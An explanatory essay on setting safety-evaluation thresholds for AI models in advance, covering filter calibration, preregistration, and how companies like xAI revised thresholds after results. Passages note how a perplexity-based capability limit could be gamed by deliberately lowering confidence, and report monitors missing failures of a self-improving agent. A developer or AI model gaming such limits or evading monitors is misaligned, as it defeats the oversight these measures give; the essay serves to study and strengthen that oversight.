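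A December 2025 assessment of companies' safety frameworks gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerances. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a disaster. A MASK score of 50% isn't a risk tolerance, because nobody knows how much more likely a disaster becomes when a model's dishonesty rate rises from 40% to 60%.

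A company that started with a risk tolerance would have to explain how it derived a test score threshold from it. If the company later learned more about how scores relate to risk, it could revise the threshold while keeping the tolerance fixed. If it didn't start with a risk tolerance, a threshold of 50% is a round number with little justification, and the company can change it without contradicting any earlier reasoning.

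### The case for changing thresholds

The best defence of changing thresholds is that the early ones were guesses. When xAI wrote its draft, no company had much experience of setting a maximum dishonesty rate. Researchers have since found faults in tests, and models have improved so much that some old thresholds no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. A company that kept a bad threshold only to be consistent would be putting its reputation ahead of safety. xAI makes part of this argument in its June framework, where it writes that its approach may change as it gains experience and insight.

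This defence is largely right, and the regrading of MASK is a fair example. But learning should sometimes make thresholds stricter or add new ones. xAI did add one measure, a limit on restricted questions, but it went from 11 marks in February 2025, which were only examples, to two numerical conditions in August. By June 2026, after 16 months of experience, it had no published number that a model could fail.

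Even a guessed threshold can be useful. If a model misses it, the company has to decide whether the model is too dangerous or the threshold was wrong, and it can publish its reasons. xAI did part of this for Grok Code Fast 1 when it argued that MASK mattered less for a coding tool. If it had also acknowledged the miss and revised the condition for coding models, readers would have known what standard to expect for the next coding model.

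Changing a threshold is most suspicious when a company gives its reason only after a model has missed the threshold. By that standard, xAI's treatment of Grok Code Fast 1 looks worse than its later regrading of MASK, because xAI introduced its argument about coding tools alongside the result it was excusing, whereas its objection to role-play applies to every model. The evidence that xAI chose the original 50% threshold after seeing results is weaker still, because it had published that figure as an example six months earlier.

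### A limit shared between companies

Several companies could agree on a shared threshold to stop any one of them from quietly moving its own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

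Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. The companies would have to agree on the test text as well as the limit, because the same model will have a lower perplexity on a standard contract than on a poem.

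Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer who wanted to stay within a limit could make a model's predictions less confident. If the probability the model gave each correct token fell from 50% to 40%, its perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5 and it would look weaker, even if its first choice of token never changed.

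Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. This can make a model better at tasks without improving its text prediction, so it could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

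## How to fix a threshold before the test

Fixing a threshold in advance takes six steps:

1. Decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and derive a target false positive rate from that.
2. Split the data into separate sets for training, calibration and testing.
3. Write a rule that turns the calibration scores into a threshold.
4. Record the rule, the threshold and the test plan in a form that outsiders can date.
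5. Run the test once.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, the results at every other threshold, and every departure from the plan.

### From costs to a target

Flores and colleagues write the average cost of a classifier's mistakes as

c(1 − π)f + (1 − c)πm

where π is the share of prompts that are harmful, f is the false positive rate, m is the share of harmful prompts missed, and c and 1 − c are the weights of a false alarm and a miss.

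Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the formula applied to Filter B from the earlier example of crossing ROC curves. Each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 100, and the totals are for 1,000 requests.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 1 | 75 | 76 |
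| 1% | 53% | 10 | 47 | 57 |
| 5% | 77% | 50 | 23 | 73 |
| 10% | 87% | 100 | 13 | 113 |

Of these four rates, 1% leads to the least harm from errors. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 10% would be the best choice. The developer can decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm without any data, but has to estimate the sensitivities from earlier data, not from the test set.

The earlier shortcut of using the weight c as the threshold works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for real traffic. In many benchmarks, half the prompts are harmful. A prompt with a 50% chance of being harmful on such a benchmark would have only a 0.1% chance in traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

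Few developers could defend the claim that a miss is exactly 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers by their average loss over only the plausible range of ratios. If a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, c ranges from 5% to 20%.

### Dividing the data

Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, can choose a threshold by cross-validation. According to scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, users should never train a classifier and tune its threshold on the same data. A classifier usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold that suits the training scores may be wrong for new examples.

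If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of one attack, all ten should go into the same set. A random split can spread them across sets, so that the test set contains near-copies of prompts that shaped the classifier or the threshold.

### A worked example

The developer of Filter B wants 95% confidence that the filter flags fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. It has 2,000 harmless prompts for calibration, none of them used in training. A threshold that flagged 20 of these would have a measured rate of 1%, but its true rate would probably be higher.

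If the developer decides in advance to flag k of the 2,000, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% equals the chance of k or fewer successes in 2,000 trials with a success rate of 1%.

| Harmless calibration prompts flagged | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 56% |
| 13 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 3.8% |

The developer can therefore flag at most 12 harmless prompts. The written rule is to put the threshold just above the 13th-highest score among the 2,000 harmless prompts. If several prompts share that score, the threshold goes above all of them.

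By the earlier formula, the true false positive rate at this threshold averages 13/2,001, or 0.65%. This margin of safety lowers Filter B's sensitivity by about 6 percentage points compared with a threshold at exactly 1%. More data would shrink this loss. With 20,000 calibration prompts, the developer could flag almost 0.9% of them while still meeting the requirement. With fewer than 299, no threshold could meet it, even one that flagged none of them.

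The developer then freezes the threshold and runs the filter once on 400 fresh harmful prompts. If it flags 188 of them, the measured sensitivity is 47%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 52%. The full claim is that the filter flags fewer than 1% of harmless prompts and between 42% and 52% of harmful ones. Each half has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%.

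Running the filter on fresh harmless prompts is also worthwhile. It should flag six or seven out of 1,000. If it flagged 25, the new prompts would almost certainly differ in kind from those in the calibration set.

### Recording the plan

There is limited evidence that preregistration improves research in general, but here it only needs to let outsiders check that the threshold came before the result. The record should be detailed enough to leave no important choice open. Vaccaro's proposed template covers the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries, and a rule for malformed or refused answers. If a language model judges the answers, its version and instructions belong in the record too. It also helps to specify which technical failures justify a rerun, because "run the test once" is otherwise hard to follow when a server crashes halfway through.

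Researchers can also write their conclusions in advance. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tried to make a small model use information it had been ignoring. The record included the sentences Xun would publish for each possible outcome.

Many researchers protect such a record with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, so a published hash lets a developer keep the plan private and prove later that it hasn't changed. If the secret is a single number such as 0.65, the developer should add some random text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could find the number by hashing every likely threshold.

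A hash doesn't show when someone made the file. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of monitors that judge whether a robot has succeeded, acknowledges that its dated and hashed files document a workflow but aren't an independent time stamp. An outside party, such as a public registry or a government institute, has to hold the hash or the plan.

### When data are scarce

A team with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts can hardly afford three separate sets. Nested cross-validation lets every prompt serve for both tuning and testing, though never for both at once:

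1. Divide the prompts into five parts, each with 20 harmful and 20 harmless ones.
2. Set one part aside. Using only the other four, choose the configuration and the threshold by ordinary cross-validation: train on three parts, score the fourth, rotate, and keep the choice that does best on average.
3. Retrain on all four parts with that choice, and measure its performance on the part set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other parts, and average the five results.

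For deployment, the team repeats the selection in step 2 on all 200 prompts.

Ordinary cross-validation stops at step 2 and reports the best score from that step. In a scikit-learn example with 1,000 records, the F1 is 0.88 on the data used to fit the classifier and 0.86 in cross-validation. Even the 0.86 is probably a little too high, because it is the best result among many thresholds.

The average from step 4 describes the whole selection procedure rather than one threshold, because each round may choose a different one. If the five thresholds are far apart, the team has too little data to say where the threshold belongs. Even with nested cross-validation, a guarantee below 1% still requires 299 harmless prompts.

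### Choosing among many candidates with a guarantee

The rule of flagging at most 12 works for one classifier because its scores put the prompts in a single order. A developer with 20 wordings of a judge's instructions has 20 different orders, and the best-looking wording may owe its place to luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method for this case, which the robot study by Muenprasitivej and Aksaray drew on. For false positives, it works as follows:

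1. Before looking at the calibration data, list all the candidates. Fix the highest acceptable false positive rate, α, and the acceptable chance of a wrong guarantee, δ.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its true rate is above α. Compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few false positives if the rate were exactly α.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number tried. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires a p-value of at most δ divided by the number of candidates.
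4. Use any candidate that remains.

With α at 1%, δ at 5% and 2,000 harmless prompts, the correction has this effect:

| Candidates | Largest acceptable p-value | Most harmless prompts a candidate may flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 6 |

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the remaining candidates simultaneously have true rates no higher than α. The developer can therefore pick whichever one catches the most attacks, even on data already used for calibration. But picking the best performer probably inflates its measured sensitivity, which needs to be measured again on new data.

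If some candidates are more likely to pass than others, the developer can avoid the correction by testing them in a fixed order. For thresholds on a single score, the natural order is from strictest to most lenient. The developer tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. A false guarantee is possible only if the first bad threshold passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however long the list is. For Filter B, this procedure would stop once a threshold flagged 13 prompts, which agrees with the earlier rule.

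Angelopoulos and colleagues require the order to be chosen without using the calibration data. A developer with no natural order can start from several points on the list and divide the 5% among them.

The method also works for error measures that can rise and fall as the threshold moves, such as the share of flagged prompts that are harmless. If no candidate threshold passes, the developer has to improve the classifier or collect new calibration data, because raising α after seeing the results would void the guarantee.

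### What reports have to disclose

In medicine, STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Its items include defining and justifying cutoffs and distinguishing those specified in advance from exploratory ones. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge whether such a study is biased, partly by checking whether the researchers specified the threshold beforehand.

Reviewers often assume that a threshold was pre-specified because the study reports one, according to Arredondo Montero (2025) in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*. Arredondo Montero wants researchers to state when they chose the threshold and to validate it on independent data.

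For AI, the closest equivalent is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It lists 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. One criterion is whether a company states which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. For full credit, the company must also disclose whether it set those scores before or after running the test. In one example, a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill, while 60% or more is weak evidence for it and calls for more tests.

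Under another STREAM criterion, a company must explain what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this publicly or with a credible third party. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Seven of them were met by no report, including the one on what would have changed the company's conclusion. At least one report met each of the other 16 in full or in part. Reporting on individual tests was worse than these combined figures suggest. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria.

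These reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out before STREAM, so the count doesn't describe the average company or current practice. More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Reed and colleagues also show why the question format should be registered along with the score. When OpenAI tested o3 on a virology benchmark with one correct option per question, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the benchmark's designers required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If the rule-out score had been 50%, o3 would have fallen below it only in the second format.

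The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework describing how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. They also state what would invalidate their case for releasing the model. The Code lets companies choose the numbers and doesn't require them to publish their frameworks in full. A framework template from METR (2025) has separate headings for deciding whether risks are acceptable and for updating model reports.

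### Registered thresholds that failed

Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't make it sensible. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, registered standards that a language-model judge had to meet before they would use it in their research. The judge failed twice, and the planned research never began.

In the first attempt, the judge estimated how likely each of four partial solutions to an arithmetic problem was to end in the right answer. Zhu and Zhang repeated some of the requests and compared the rankings. They required a median correlation of 0.90 and got 0.40. In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten candidates, and Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged a day later. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, and 78% did.

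Other measures would have made the second result look much better. The judge picked the same top candidate in 95% of the repeats and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. Zhu and Zhang reported both figures but still counted the result as a failure, because they had ruled out changing the measure.

The judge could hardly have passed. In the first attempt, its probabilities typically shifted by 0.007 between repeats, while its probabilities for the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by less than a billionth. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so they could not be ranked by correctness. A pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have shown that the judge could not meet either standard.

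Zhu and Zhang now recommend running a pilot, testing the pass mark in simulation, and freezing it only if a sound system would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. Safety teams could use the same check. Suppose a team registers the claim that its filter catches at least 90% of attacks, with 95% confidence, and tests the filter on 400 prompts. A filter that really catches 92% would pass only about a third of the time, while one that catches 95% would nearly always pass. The team needs to know this before it commits to 400 prompts.

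#### A breach of protocol

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, tested whether a system of connected language-model modules learns better when each module sees only its own part of the evidence. Marincat deposited the protocol and decision rules with an outside archive before generating the random seeds, and planned to evaluate nothing until all 60 systems had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so Marincat saw results before reaching the final verdict and before correcting an error in the plan, which gave the number of test cases as 1,224 instead of 2,448.

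The paper discloses all this, and the breach probably didn't affect the main finding. Marincat had required an advantage of at least 20 percentage points in at least 11 of 12 matched pairs, and the smallest advantage was 39 points. A result that barely passed would deserve more suspicion. In an earlier study, Marincat had required a median accuracy of 70% and recorded a result of 69.88% as a failure.

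### When the data or the model changes

Xun's study included a detector to flag when the small model needed help. It raised no false alarms on calibration data, but on the final test it raised them in about 7% of the cases that needed no help, above the registered limit of 2%. It also missed all 2,400 answers that did need help. Xun attributes this to a difference between the calibration and test data. The calibration set also had only eight simulated problems for validation, so the absence of false alarms there was weak evidence that the detector worked.

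Xun recommends reporting how often a detector fires on the data it will be used on. This check is easy to run because it requires no labels. A detector that never fires, or suddenly fires twice as often as before, needs attention regardless of its calibration results.

If the data keep shifting, a developer can register a rule for updating the threshold instead of a fixed number. The developer of Filter B could draw 2,000 recent harmless requests every month and reset the threshold to flag at most 12 of them. But over a year, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one month's threshold would flag more than 1% of all harmless requests. To be 95% confident that every month's threshold stays within 1%, the developer would have to flag at most 8 of the 2,000 requests each month.

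A changed model needs a new test, but developers don't always know when a model has changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months after Google added refusals at the API level. Zhu and Zhang found that even the same dated version of a model, given the same request on the same day, returned a different ranking about one time in five. They suggest combining several answers by a rule fixed in advance. In a simulation, rankings that each combined nine answers agreed 99.9% of the time.

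A judge's scores can drift even when the tested model stays the same. Developers can check for this by having the judge score the same set of answers before and after each evaluation and comparing any change with a registered limit.

### Secret tests and dependent evaluators

Evaluators keep some tests secret so that developers can't train on them, or because the questions are dangerous. Readers then can't check whether the evaluator dropped awkward questions after seeing the results. Publishing a hash of the test set before the test partly solves this problem, because an auditor with access to the questions can later confirm that they didn't change. For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues accept a statement from an independent third party that has seen them.

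SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, forbids developers to train on any part of its tests and gives them only overall scores, so that they can't target particular questions. Developers can still learn something about the test from each overall score, as the attack on Kaggle's leaderboard showed, so the number of runs needs a limit too.

An outside evaluator may also depend on the developer for money and for access to the next model, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient threshold or accept the developer's reading of a borderline score. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developer's where it considers disclosure appropriate, and corrects them if it finds errors. It would also help if both sides agreed on the threshold before the evaluator got access to the model, and if the developer named all its evaluators in advance. Without that list, a developer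 could commission five evaluations and quote the most favourable.

### Revising a threshold openly

McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Under the EU Code, companies should keep a changelog of how and why they updated their frameworks, with dates and version numbers.

To revise a threshold honestly, a developer keeps the old result on the record, including whether it passed the old threshold. The developer also explains what was wrong with that threshold and who had seen which results at the time of the change. The new threshold then applies to data collected after the change. If the old results still matter, the developer can report them under both thresholds and label the outcome under the new one as exploratory.

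After the detector failed, Xun registered an amendment that removed it before collecting new data. The redesigned system also missed its target, and the paper reports both failures.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) shows a longer series of revisions. It tests monitors that should raise an alarm when a self-improving AI agent fails, and lists each registered prediction as held, failed or undetermined. In the second round on one game, the monitor missed 13 of 64 failures, and the prediction failed. After a revision, the third round produced only 11 failures, but the plan required more than 20, so the result was undetermined. After another revision, the monitor missed 4 of 76 failures in the fourth round. The researchers then left it unchanged, and it missed 1 of 20 and 1 of 70 in the next two rounds.
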